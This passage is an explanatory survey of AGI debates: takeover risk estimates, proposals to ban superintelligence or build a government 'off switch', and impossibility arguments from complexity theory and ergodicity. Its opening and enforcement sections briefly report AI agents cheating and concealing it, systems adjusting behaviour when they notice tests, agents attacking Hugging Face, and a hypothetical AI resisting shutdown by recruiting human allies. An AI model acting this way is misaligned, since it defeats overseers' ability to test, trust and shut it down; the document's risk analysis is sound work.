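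Christiano thinks the July incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, but according to Wiblin's summary it lacked two important escalations: the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. There is good evidence of cheating and concealment, but the later steps toward a takeover are still a forecast. Better tests may not settle whether those steps would follow, because systems can notice that they are being tested and adjust their behavior. Gibbs (2026) quotes him saying that they already do this, in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

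He has no mathematical model behind the phrase "high risk" and calls any number a subjective opinion. He would put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he expects the real figure to be lower. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he also gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown. That forecast is only about what AI could do, and a takeover would also require people to lose control of it.

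These numbers are well below MIRI's, but Christiano still wants developers to slow down now. He told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. His own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is pursuing an alternative, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

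### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for a ban came a year before Christiano's lectures. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and "strong public buy-in". In a preamble, the institute describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

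The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan. At one point the website showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatures are evidence of broad political appeal but little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, since few of the people who signed study AI.

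Signatories read the statement differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause that campaigners sought in 2023. Both readings fit because the statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree or whether the public does. The ban might be short if a majority of experts is enough, but it might never end if near-unanimity is required.

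The statement would also leave AGI legal if it falls short of superintelligence. A bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 goes further. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), a summary of the bill defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would cover AGI under most definitions. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and courts could dissolve companies that did. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to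 pass Congress. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit superintelligence.

### Whether anyone could enforce a halt

MIRI thinks a national law would not be enough, even if a few close allies copied it. For now, it wants governments to build an "off switch" by identifying the companies involved, tracking the specialised chips, confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites and agreeing in advance who can order a shutdown. Governments could do this before deciding on a ban, and could also use the off switch for smaller accidents. One commenter on LessWrong who called a long halt "both expensive and risky" strongly supported the off switch.

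Chips are the most promising thing to monitor, because frontier training needs so many of them and so much electricity. But algorithms keep improving. If the computation needed to train a given model kept halving every eight months, a government would have to lower its limit on computation 64-fold over four years to keep blocking that model, and would have to inspect many more computers. A lasting halt would therefore also have to cover research on better algorithms, which is harder to monitor than chips.

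Christiano wants companies to pause this kind of research until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets. He worries, Patel reports, that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while its developer was still trying to control it, after which stopping would no longer help. A late ban would face the same problem, since someone would have to guard or destroy the existing models. And the longer governments wait, the more the economy depends on AI. Christiano also worries, Gibbs reports, that an AI system resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether the danger came from AI or from a government abusing it.

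The usual objection to stopping is that China would continue. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, replies that superintelligence would threaten every country no matter who built it, so each has its own reason to agree to stop. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti wants the United States to start with bilateral agreements and to deter development elsewhere. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also proposed that the United States and China negotiate a pause in frontier training until alignment has made enough progress, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*. But the two countries share an interest in stopping only if both governments believe in the danger, since a government that thinks it could control superintelligence has a strong reason to cheat.

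Even a voluntary slowdown within one country faces obstacles. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called on companies to "pace the frontier" together, but says this could break antitrust law unless the government grants a waiver. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google already face a lawsuit for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, but its four commitments concern internal controls and outside assessment, not speed.

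These difficulties make a permanent, watertight ban look unlikely for now. They are much weaker objections to chip tracking, better security, or a pause of a year or two that a few governments could verify. MIRI thinks a far longer pause is necessary, since its researchers could easily imagine the alignment problem taking several generations to solve.

### Where this camp parts from the responsible builders

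The main disagreement is over how much risk would remain after a careful developer had done everything in DeepMind's plan. Shah and colleagues think monitoring, better training and AI-assisted oversight could make the risk acceptable, at least for the systems they expect next. MIRI thinks these methods would leave most of the danger of superintelligence in place. If MIRI is right, it hardly matters whether the most careful company builds it first, so the argument that a responsible developer should lead the race fails.

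The two camps hold similar views about what a single company can achieve by refusing to build AGI. MIRI writes that a cautious project may halt but "this does nothing to prevent other, incautious projects from storming ahead", and Shah and colleagues say nearly the same about restraint. The builders conclude that they should stay at the frontier and push for common standards, while MIRI concludes that governments must stop everyone. Even if one company's refusal did not slow any rival, it could plausibly make a common rule easier to pass. When the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and said that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Miotti credited him with alerting lawmakers around the world. Miotti campaigns for a ban, so he may overstate the effect.

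Many people inside the companies now hold a position between the camps. By 6 October 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026). Anthropic had called in June for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Under that approach, development continues until somebody finds a good enough reason to stop it, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence would require developers to wait until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe to go on.

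## The arguments that AGI is impossible or computationally out of reach

People who want to build AGI carefully and those who want to forbid it agree that it could be built. A smaller group of researchers deny this, and if they are right, both camps are planning for a machine that will never exist. Van Rooij and colleagues argue from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Landgrebe and Smith argue from the mathematics of complex systems.

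Both arguments have forerunners. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill depends on having a body and on background common sense that nobody can write out as rules. This was a strong objection to the AI programs of his day, which followed hand-written rules, but it is weaker against neural networks, which learn from examples. In 1989 the physicist Roger Penrose drew on Kurt Gödel's theorem that for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that those rules cannot prove. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that the statement is true, so mathematical insight cannot consist in running a program. The usual reply is that she knows this only if she knows the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about whatever rules a brain might follow. Saba (2022), reviewing Landgrebe and Smith's book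 *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, counts Penrose among the earlier sceptics and calls the book perhaps the strongest argument yet made against strong AI.

### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij and colleagues start from assumptions that favour AGI. They assume that human thought is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist, and they ask how hard it would be to find. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can freely use any machine-learning method, present or future. Dr. Ingenia can also keep drawing error-free, unbiased examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it.

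They call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning. Let each situation *s* be a string of *n* bits, and let *D* be the distribution that the examples come from. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that people might show in situation *s*. The engineer must find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit *K*, such that

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

where *s* comes at random from *D*. The engineer's method need not work every time, only with probability *δ*(*n*) or more.

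The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the chance that a random guess is right. If 2 of 16 possible behaviours are ones people might show, a guess succeeds one time in eight. The quantities *ε* and *δ* only have to be "non-negligible", which means that for some constant *d* they stay at or above 1/*n*^*d* once *n* is large. With *d* = 2 and situations of 1,000 bits, a method would only have to beat guessing by one in a million, in one attempt out of a million. Van Rooij and colleagues made the requirement this weak on purpose. They reason that if no practical method can meet it with perfect data, nobody will learn a convincing imitation of a person from messy real-world data.

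To show that no fast method exists, they prove that one would also solve a problem that computer scientists already consider hard. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The other problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can draw pairs (*x*, *y*) from some distribution, where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit, and also receives a size limit *k*. The solver knows that one of two things is true:

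- *Perfect*: some efficient program of size at most *k* always predicts *y* correctly from *x*.
- *Chance*: no program of size at most *k*, however long it runs, predicts *y* with probability above 1/2 + 2^(−*n*^(1−*γ*)), where *γ* is a constant between 0 and 1.

The extra term in the chance case shrinks so quickly that such a program does hardly better than a coin toss. The two cases are almost as different as they could be, but distinguishing them is still hard.

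Suppose there were a fast method for AI-by-Learning. The solver could give it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, and set *K* equal to *k*. The solver would test the program it returned on new pairs, repeat the process enough times, and keep the program with the best score. In the perfect case, at least one run will almost certainly produce a program that does noticeably better than guessing, while in the chance case no program of that size can. The solver could therefore use the best score to tell the two cases apart, which would solve Perfect-vs-Chance fast. If that problem can't be solved fast, then no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

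They conclude from it that any AI companies produce in the next few decades is at best a "decoy", which seems human in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because anyone who could quickly learn the pieces and quickly join them would have a fast method for the whole. They also argue that no one can call AGI inevitable, since that would require a method sure to find it in a realistic time.

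### Whether the proof is about people

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the weak point in van Rooij and colleagues' proof is a change in what *D* means. They introduce *D* in AI-by-Learning as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof requires the learning method to handle whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which may have nothing to do with people. A method could fail on those distributions and still learn human behaviour well. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every distribution of this general kind. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some easily computed functions are hard to learn from examples.

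Guerzhoy shows that the proof contains an error by applying it to another task. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. If "photograph" replaces "situation" and "label" replaces "behaviour", every step still follows, including the conclusion that learning to label ImageNet is intractable. But a neural network learned to do it in 2012. By the same reasoning, no one could train a program to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. The proof applies to these tasks as much as to human behaviour because it uses no facts about people.

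Van Rooij and colleagues believe that their idealised conditions make the result a lower bound, so the real task can only be harder. Perfect data and a low bar do make the engineer's task easier, but having to cope with any distribution makes it harder, and they have not shown that the idealised task is still easier than learning from people. Guerzhoy compares this with the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. That problem is hard in general but easy for formulas whose clauses have only two terms each, so showing that a particular formula is hard requires examining that formula.

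Their one restriction on *D* is that a fast procedure must be able to generate examples from it. Guerzhoy answers that this rules out very little. A fast procedure can produce strings of symbols that no person would write, or compute each *y* with a cryptographic function designed so that nobody can work out the pattern. Real human behaviour has much more structure. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and people mostly write grammatical sentences.

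A defender of the theorem could try to show that human behaviour includes functions that are hard to learn. With pen and paper, a person can in principle carry out any algorithm, as van Rooij and colleagues themselves hold, and some algorithms scramble their input beyond recovery. Guerzhoy thinks this defence would be difficult. Learning may become much easier if the examples include the person's working, but without it the task may become unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. Other people could not predict those messages either, so a machine that failed would be no worse than a person.

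The proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. No method is best for every problem, but a method can suit one kind of problem very well. Convolutional networks, for example, are good at learning from photographs because they search for the same small features all over an image. Some bias may suit human thought equally well, though perhaps nobody will ever find it. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI can be learned from data, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. They do not appear to have published a reply.

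The low bar also causes a problem, because language models seem to clear it. They guess the next word of a human text correctly far more often than a random choice from their vocabulary would. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that the theorem describes how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success at one size does not refute it. But then the theorem does not show that a particular system has failed at the size it handles, and only tests of that system could.

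Even a correct proof might not apply to AGI as most people use the term. Van Rooij and colleagues consider a program that does what people would do, while Morris and colleagues define AGI by how well a system performs. Stockfish beats every human chess player without choosing moves the way people do. Developers can also train models with automatic checks, so that the models learn from results as well as human examples. A proof that machines can't learn to imitate people would therefore not rule out a machine that does people's work.

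### The hardness assumption

The theorem is also conditional. Van Rooij and colleagues take the difficulty of Perfect-vs-Chance from Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, who proved that it is NP-hard. This means that a fast solution to it would give fast solutions to every problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. Hirahara's proof uses randomised procedures. To conclude that no fast solution exists, one must therefore assume that randomised algorithms cannot quickly solve every problem in NP, or in symbols

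NP ⊄ BPP

This assumption implies P ≠ NP, but nobody knows whether the converse holds, so it may be slightly stronger. Most complexity theorists believe both, and nobody has proved either.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI models had disproved a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reported. According to the hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the formula. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* and Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* both explain that OpenAI's algorithm takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open. The Root.cz article adds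 that the algorithm can also count a formula's solutions. The proof-checking program Lean verified a slightly weaker time bound than the one OpenAI published, but that bound is enough to refute the hypothesis. The refutation does not affect the Ingenia theorem, which never relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

An algorithm that beats exponential time does weaken the practical conclusion somewhat, though. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to human complexity would necessarily take an "astronomical" amount of resources. Even with the assumption above, NP-hardness only rules out polynomial growth, and growth can be faster than polynomial without being astronomical. If a problem of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps, the number of steps has 271 digits when *n* is 900. A running time of 2^√*n* is not polynomial either, but for the same problem it comes to 2³⁰, or about a billion steps,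 which a laptop can do in seconds. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a common basis for expecting exponential growth. According to Enter.co, hundreds of papers assumed it to show that other problems have no fast solution, and those results now lack that support.

Hirahara's hard cases also depend on a tight limit on program size. In each perfect case, the program that predicts *y* computes a linear function, meaning it adds up certain bits of *x* and reports whether the total is odd or even. Ordinary linear algebra finds such a rule quickly. As Hirahara points out, the hard part is deciding whether the rule fits into a program within the limit. Listing which of the *n* bits count takes only about *n* bits, so an engineer with that much memory could learn all of these cases. Each instance of the task has a fixed limit, but van Rooij and colleagues allow Dr. Ingenia to buy more memory and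 work with a larger limit, as real developers do. Under cryptographic assumptions, researchers have found functions that stay hard to learn without so tight a limit, so van Rooij and colleagues could repair this part of their argument by adding such assumptions. They would still have to show that human behaviour contains such functions in some way that matters, so they would still face Guerzhoy's objection.

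### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and Smith, a philosopher, made their case against AGI in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) and defended it against its critics in October 2026. They argue that computers run algorithms, and that algorithms implement mathematical models. If nobody can construct an adequate model of human intelligence, no amount of computation will reproduce it, however fast computers are.

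They think nobody can, because a human being is a complex system. Explicit equations capture the behaviour of what they call a logic system. But the parts of a complex system, such as an organism or an economy, change over time and act differently in different contexts, and energy keeps flowing through the system, so it never settles into equilibrium. Complex systems are also non-ergodic, and the formal part of the argument depends on this property.

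A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Someone who throws one die 10,000 times will get an average of about 3.5, and so will someone who throws 10,000 dice once. For a quantity *X* that changes with time *t*, the condition is

lim(*T* → ∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = *E*[*X*]

The left side is the average over time along a single history. The right side is the average over all possible histories, or the ensemble average. A process is non-ergodic if the two differ or if the average over time does not converge. Mathematically, an ergodic system cannot be split into two regions of nonzero probability that its histories never leave.

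Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round the player tosses a fair coin. Heads turns every $100 into $150, and tails turns it into $60. Averaged over all possible histories, the growth factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the gamble seems to pay 5% a round. But one player who goes on playing will win about half the rounds and lose the other half. The growth factor per round over the long run is then

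√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5% a round. Suppose that many players start with $100 each and play 100 rounds. Their average wealth should rise to about $13,150, because a few of them will become enormously rich, while the typical player will have about 52 cents left. Anyone who used the average over all players to predict what would happen to one of them would usually be badly wrong.

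### From distribution shift to impossibility

The next step concerns how machine learning works. In supervised learning, developers choose a model *f* that makes few errors on a set of *n* examples. If *ℓ* measures the size of an error, the average error on the examples is

*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ *ℓ*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Developers use this to estimate the true risk *R*(*f*), the expected error on new cases. The estimate is good if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. If they come from a different one, which is called distribution shift, a model can do very well in training and in tests and then fail in use.

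Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and the world it operates in are both non-ergodic, so new situations will always include some that the training data did not cover. On their account, no sample of human behaviour can be adequate, however large, so a machine that learns from samples will never have general intelligence. They say that no machine, current or future, will ever have it.

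Two well-known results seem to count against these arguments. One, the universal approximation theorem of 1989, states that a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. If intelligent behaviour is such a function from inputs to outputs, some network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that training on finite data will find it. The theorem also assumes a fixed function and a fixed domain, and they deny that intelligence provides either. Their first point is plainly right, so the theorem does not show that AGI is achievable.

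The usual argument that a computer could do what a brain does is based on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. In David Deutsch's version, the computer has to be a quantum computer, because a classical one cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. Landgrebe and Smith's main reply is that nobody could obtain a brain's equations and starting state. They add that the standard equation for such a simulation describes a closed system, which a brain is not. They also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict what an open environment will do next.

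That last reply seems mistaken. A real brain cannot predict an open environment either, and Landgrebe and Smith still regard it as intelligent. If an exact simulation responded to events as the brain would, being unable to forecast the weather would not make it less intelligent than the brain. The difficulty of getting the starting state is a much better objection, but it only applies to attempts to copy a particular brain.

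### Whether general intelligence needs a perfect model

Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet a schoolchild can model it completely, so non-ergodicity alone does not make a system impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is simple and say that real complex systems are not like it. If so, something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model.

Non-ergodicity also doesn't always bring distribution shift. Imagine a bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Somebody draws one coin and tosses it forever. Over all possible draws, half the tosses are heads, but in any single history the proportion is 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. The distribution of histories doesn't change, however, so a program trained on many of them can learn to infer the kind of coin from the first few tosses and predict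 the rest correctly about 90% of the time.

Even where the distribution does shift, Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that low error in training does not guarantee low error later, which does not prove that the model will fail. Drivers who learned in one city have no guarantee of driving well in another, but most do. How badly a model fails depends on how far the new situations differ from the old ones and on what the model learned. Landgrebe and Smith do not have a theorem that covers every possible learner and every possible shift.

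Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that the book shows at most that AGI is practically impossible with the mathematics we now have. To show more, Landgrebe and Smith would have to prove that no other kind of model could exist, and he doubts that they have surveyed even the existing kinds. They count three types of logic that a computer can handle, and he names three more. He also notes that the specialists they rely on for their account of complex systems wrote that such systems are "algorithmic" and that people can understand them.

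Human beings are the hardest case for the argument. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. They are also strict materialists, so they cannot attribute this ability to a soul or anything else non-physical. By their own account, then, at least one kind of physical system deals with an open and changing world without a complete mathematical model of it.

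Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, questions how well people cope with complex systems. Nobody can foresee a stock market crash, and computer models, despite their faults, are the best tools anyone has for coping with hurricanes. People get by with rough approximations, which a machine could do too. They cannot accurately model everything that matters, so AGI does not have to either. Rapaport makes a similar point about self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith want the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't have it, and a car that has fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough.

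Landgrebe and Smith also argue that the brain is itself a complex system, so nobody can model it well enough to emulate it in software. Simon replies that copying a particular thing is different from making another thing of the same type. Forecasters cannot predict to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Engineers might need to model a particular person's brain accurately to upload that person's mind, but to build AGI they need only make something in the broad class of systems with human-level intelligence.

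Rapaport goes further. He thinks AI research aims to find out how much of cognition computers can carry out, by whatever means, and is not about brains at all. He distinguishes simulation, in which a machine gives the same results, from emulation, in which it gets them in the same way. For example, two programs can sort a list into the same order by entirely different steps. There is also no generic brain to emulate. Human abilities cover a wide range, and a machine would only have to fall within it.

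Landgrebe and Smith might instead make a weaker claim, that a system must itself be complex to be intelligent, even if it does not copy a brain. Simon considers this claim and finds no clear reason why a digital system could not be complex in their sense. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few fixed rules, produces very complicated patterns. Neural networks change constantly during training, and the usual training procedure is non-ergodic, since it can get stuck in one region of possible settings and never visit the others. Even if digital systems could not be complex enough, engineers can already grow small clusters of living nerve cells and use them.

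These examples also bear on the inference from "nobody can write the equations" to "nobody can build it". Natural selection produced brains without equations for them, and developers already train networks whose inner workings they cannot fully describe, so they do not need to understand a mind in detail before trying to build one. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that such a network is still a mathematical model, though an implicit one, and inherits the limits of its data. That may prove true of every network anyone ever trains, but it is a prediction about what training can achieve, which a definition of ergodicity cannot settle.

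Landgrebe and Smith suggest testing machines on continually renewed tasks that were not in their training data. They predict that the machines will fail, because machines cannot handle sequences they have never met. The machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an awkward case for this prediction, since no training data could have contained a proof that nobody had found. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that mathematics has fixed rules and belongs with their logic systems. The better test would then be work in which the rules and circumstances keep changing, such as running a business through a crisis. Their argument would be stronger there, but it would be a claim about how well machines perform, which one good enough machine would refute.

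Simon still thinks the question behind the book is a good one. Nobody knows how much human intelligence depends on the particular complexity of the body and brain. If it depends heavily on that complexity, digital machines may fall short for a long time in ways that current tests do not reveal. A reader who reviewed the book for Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* chose it after looking for the best book-length argument against imminent doom from AI. The book's argument is a serious reason to doubt AGI, though far from a proof that nobody can build it.

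### What responsibility would mean if either argument were sound

If AGI were impossible, much of the work described in the previous two sections would have no purpose. Nobody could build the systems that Shah and colleagues are preparing for, which would perform at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. MIRI would be asking governments to inspect the world's chips to prevent something that could not happen. Researchers who spend their careers on controlling superintelligence could do more good elsewhere, and investors who expect AGI to repay hundreds of billions of dollars would lose much of their money.

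Some safety work, such as monitoring agents, confining them and keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals, would make sense whether or not AI ever reached human level. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not have to be AGI. Landgrebe and Smith subtitled their book *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, but Simon ends his review by saying that he is still afraid. Their argument could not remove all grounds for fear, because even a machine that is hopeless at conversation could break into a power grid.

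Landgrebe and Smith's argument would make some present uses of AI look more dangerous. If models become unreliable whenever circumstances change, then a company that lets them act unsupervised in an open environment is taking a risk that good test results cannot rule out. Landgrebe and Smith say that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. They blame unreviewed code for higher maintenance costs and failures in service, and give Amazon's outages in March 2026 as an example. A responsible developer who believed them would spend money on reviewers instead of on preparing for superintelligence.

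Van Rooij and colleagues worry more about people who believe that AGI is already close. Some psychologists have proposed replacing human participants in experiments with language models, and some employers are replacing their staff. If the models resemble people only on the surface, the psychologists will learn false things about the human mind, and the employers will depend on a growing number of hidden, badly paid workers to make the systems appear to work. These harms do not depend on the Ingenia theorem, so people who reject the proof still have to deal with them. Van Rooij and colleagues want cognitive scientists to stop trying to build a mind and to use computation instead to state and test theories.

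## The case that AGI is the wrong goal even if it is feasible

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also want researchers to give up AGI as a "north-star goal", meaning one large aim that guides a whole field, but their reasons would hold even if AGI were proved possible. The sixteen of them work at universities, research institutes and companies, including Google and Hugging Face, and presented their argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They describe six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals, and they regard all six as older problems that talk of AGI makes worse.

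### The six traps

People fall into the "illusion of consensus" when they use the same word and assume that they share an aim. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues contrast AGI with algorithmic fairness, for which researchers have written conflicting mathematical definitions. Many now accept that choosing between those definitions also means choosing between values. AGI has many meanings too, but journalists and researchers often mention it as if everyone had the same one in mind. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to disagree openly about AGI, rather than end the disagreement, because it shows where their values conflict.

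Vague goals also lead to what they call "supercharging bad science". In one study, researchers offered a model's ability to link particular objects to a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without considering whether this ability matched human imagination. Researchers also explore their data until they find something interesting, then report it as the result of a test they had planned from the start. A precise hypothesis makes this easier to catch. If the hypothesis is only that a model has moved closer to AGI, almost any improvement will seem to confirm it.

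"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a goal as purely technical when it depends on political or ethical choices. One example is the measure of "universal intelligence" that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. They add up how well an agent *π* does in every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *V* is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complicated ones, so a puzzle with short rules counts for more than nursing, which would take an enormous program to describe. This weighting may be a sensible convention for a theorist, but it is still a choice about which abilities matter.

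Researchers may also adopt a goal because of luck or rewards rather than its merits, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the "goal lottery". A top score on a popular benchmark brings reputation and money, even when it poorly predicts how a model will perform in real use. Some researchers have tried to bring variety back into the field with ARC, a set of puzzles that people find easy and AI finds hard. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think ARC has become another contest for the top score, with intense media attention.

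Developers take on "generality debt" when they call a system general and put off deciding what it is for. The term is modeled on technical debt, the extra work that programmers face later when they take shortcuts now. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, from handling many tasks to handling many kinds of data, and most papers don't specify which one they use. The problem shows up in "holistic" benchmarks, which usually bundle separate tasks, so a model can do well overall without being good at anything its users need.

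The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is leaving most people out of the choice of goals. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it developed systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, although OpenAI's public definition does not mention profit. The two companies had privately defined a goal that they expected to affect everyone. The cost of computing also keeps most universities from competing with them.

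Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue more convincingly that these problems exist than that the pursuit of AGI causes them. They rely on examples and do not compare research that aims at AGI with research that does not. Some of their examples have little to do with AGI. Image-recognition software, for instance, was still mistaking Black people for gorillas more than eight years after the first reports. That software had a narrow purpose, so giving up AGI as a goal would not have fixed the problem.

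### What they recommend instead

Their first recommendation is to describe goals in much more specific language. Patients and doctors can judge a goal like "find this cancer a year earlier without more false alarms" and tell whether anyone has reached it. With a vaguer goal, developers can pursue one thing while the public thinks they are pursuing another.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also recommend pluralism, which means having many goals and several ways to reach each. In practice, funders could spread computing power over different kinds of research instead of putting most of it into AGI. They accept that a shared goal is sometimes necessary, for example in response to climate change, but they don't think a research field should start by assuming it needs one. They also want more people to help choose the goals, including users, experts in other fields, the workers who label data and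 anyone the technology will affect.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take seriously the opposing view that AGI is a good goal that needs a better definition. Morris and colleagues modelled their levels of AGI on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, and a standard of that kind could tie each level to particular risks. This would bring the disagreements and the values into the open. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps they describe.

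They still reject it for three reasons. People usually want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, but unifying the field conflicts with having many specific goals. "Intelligence" and "generality" also carry so much cultural weight that even careful definitions will feed hype. And if the field must have one overarching goal, they would prefer "the support and benefit of human beings".

The point about hype is the most convincing, since a researcher who defines AGI carefully has no control over how an advertiser uses the word. The first reason will persuade only people who already accept the recommendations. The alternative goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose is at least as vague as AGI, because people disagree about what benefits them as much as about intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would answer that researchers have established ways to test whether a technology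 meets its users' needs. That is true of a particular product and a particular group of users, so it is an argument for specific goals.

### Testing a system that has no defined purpose

A problem similar to generality debt, but more alarming, arises in safety engineering. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once helped lead Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that a system meant to do anything cannot be safe. Their paper, summarised by Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, also traces the pursuit of AGI to the eugenics movement. This historical claim is controversial, but the engineering argument does not depend on it.

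Engineers test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. They can test a bridge because they know roughly what traffic and wind it must withstand. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain that nobody can specify such "standard operating conditions" for what some developers have advertised as a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". Gebru and Torres argue that without knowing those conditions, nobody can design tests to establish what the system is and is not fit to do. They want developers to build well-defined systems with a limited scope instead.

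Gebru also argued on the podcast Reimagining the Internet that if a company trains a model on much of the internet and does not disclose the data, outsiders cannot tell whether the data included the test. She does not object to using language models as components of systems that help people with particular tasks, as researchers did with earlier models.

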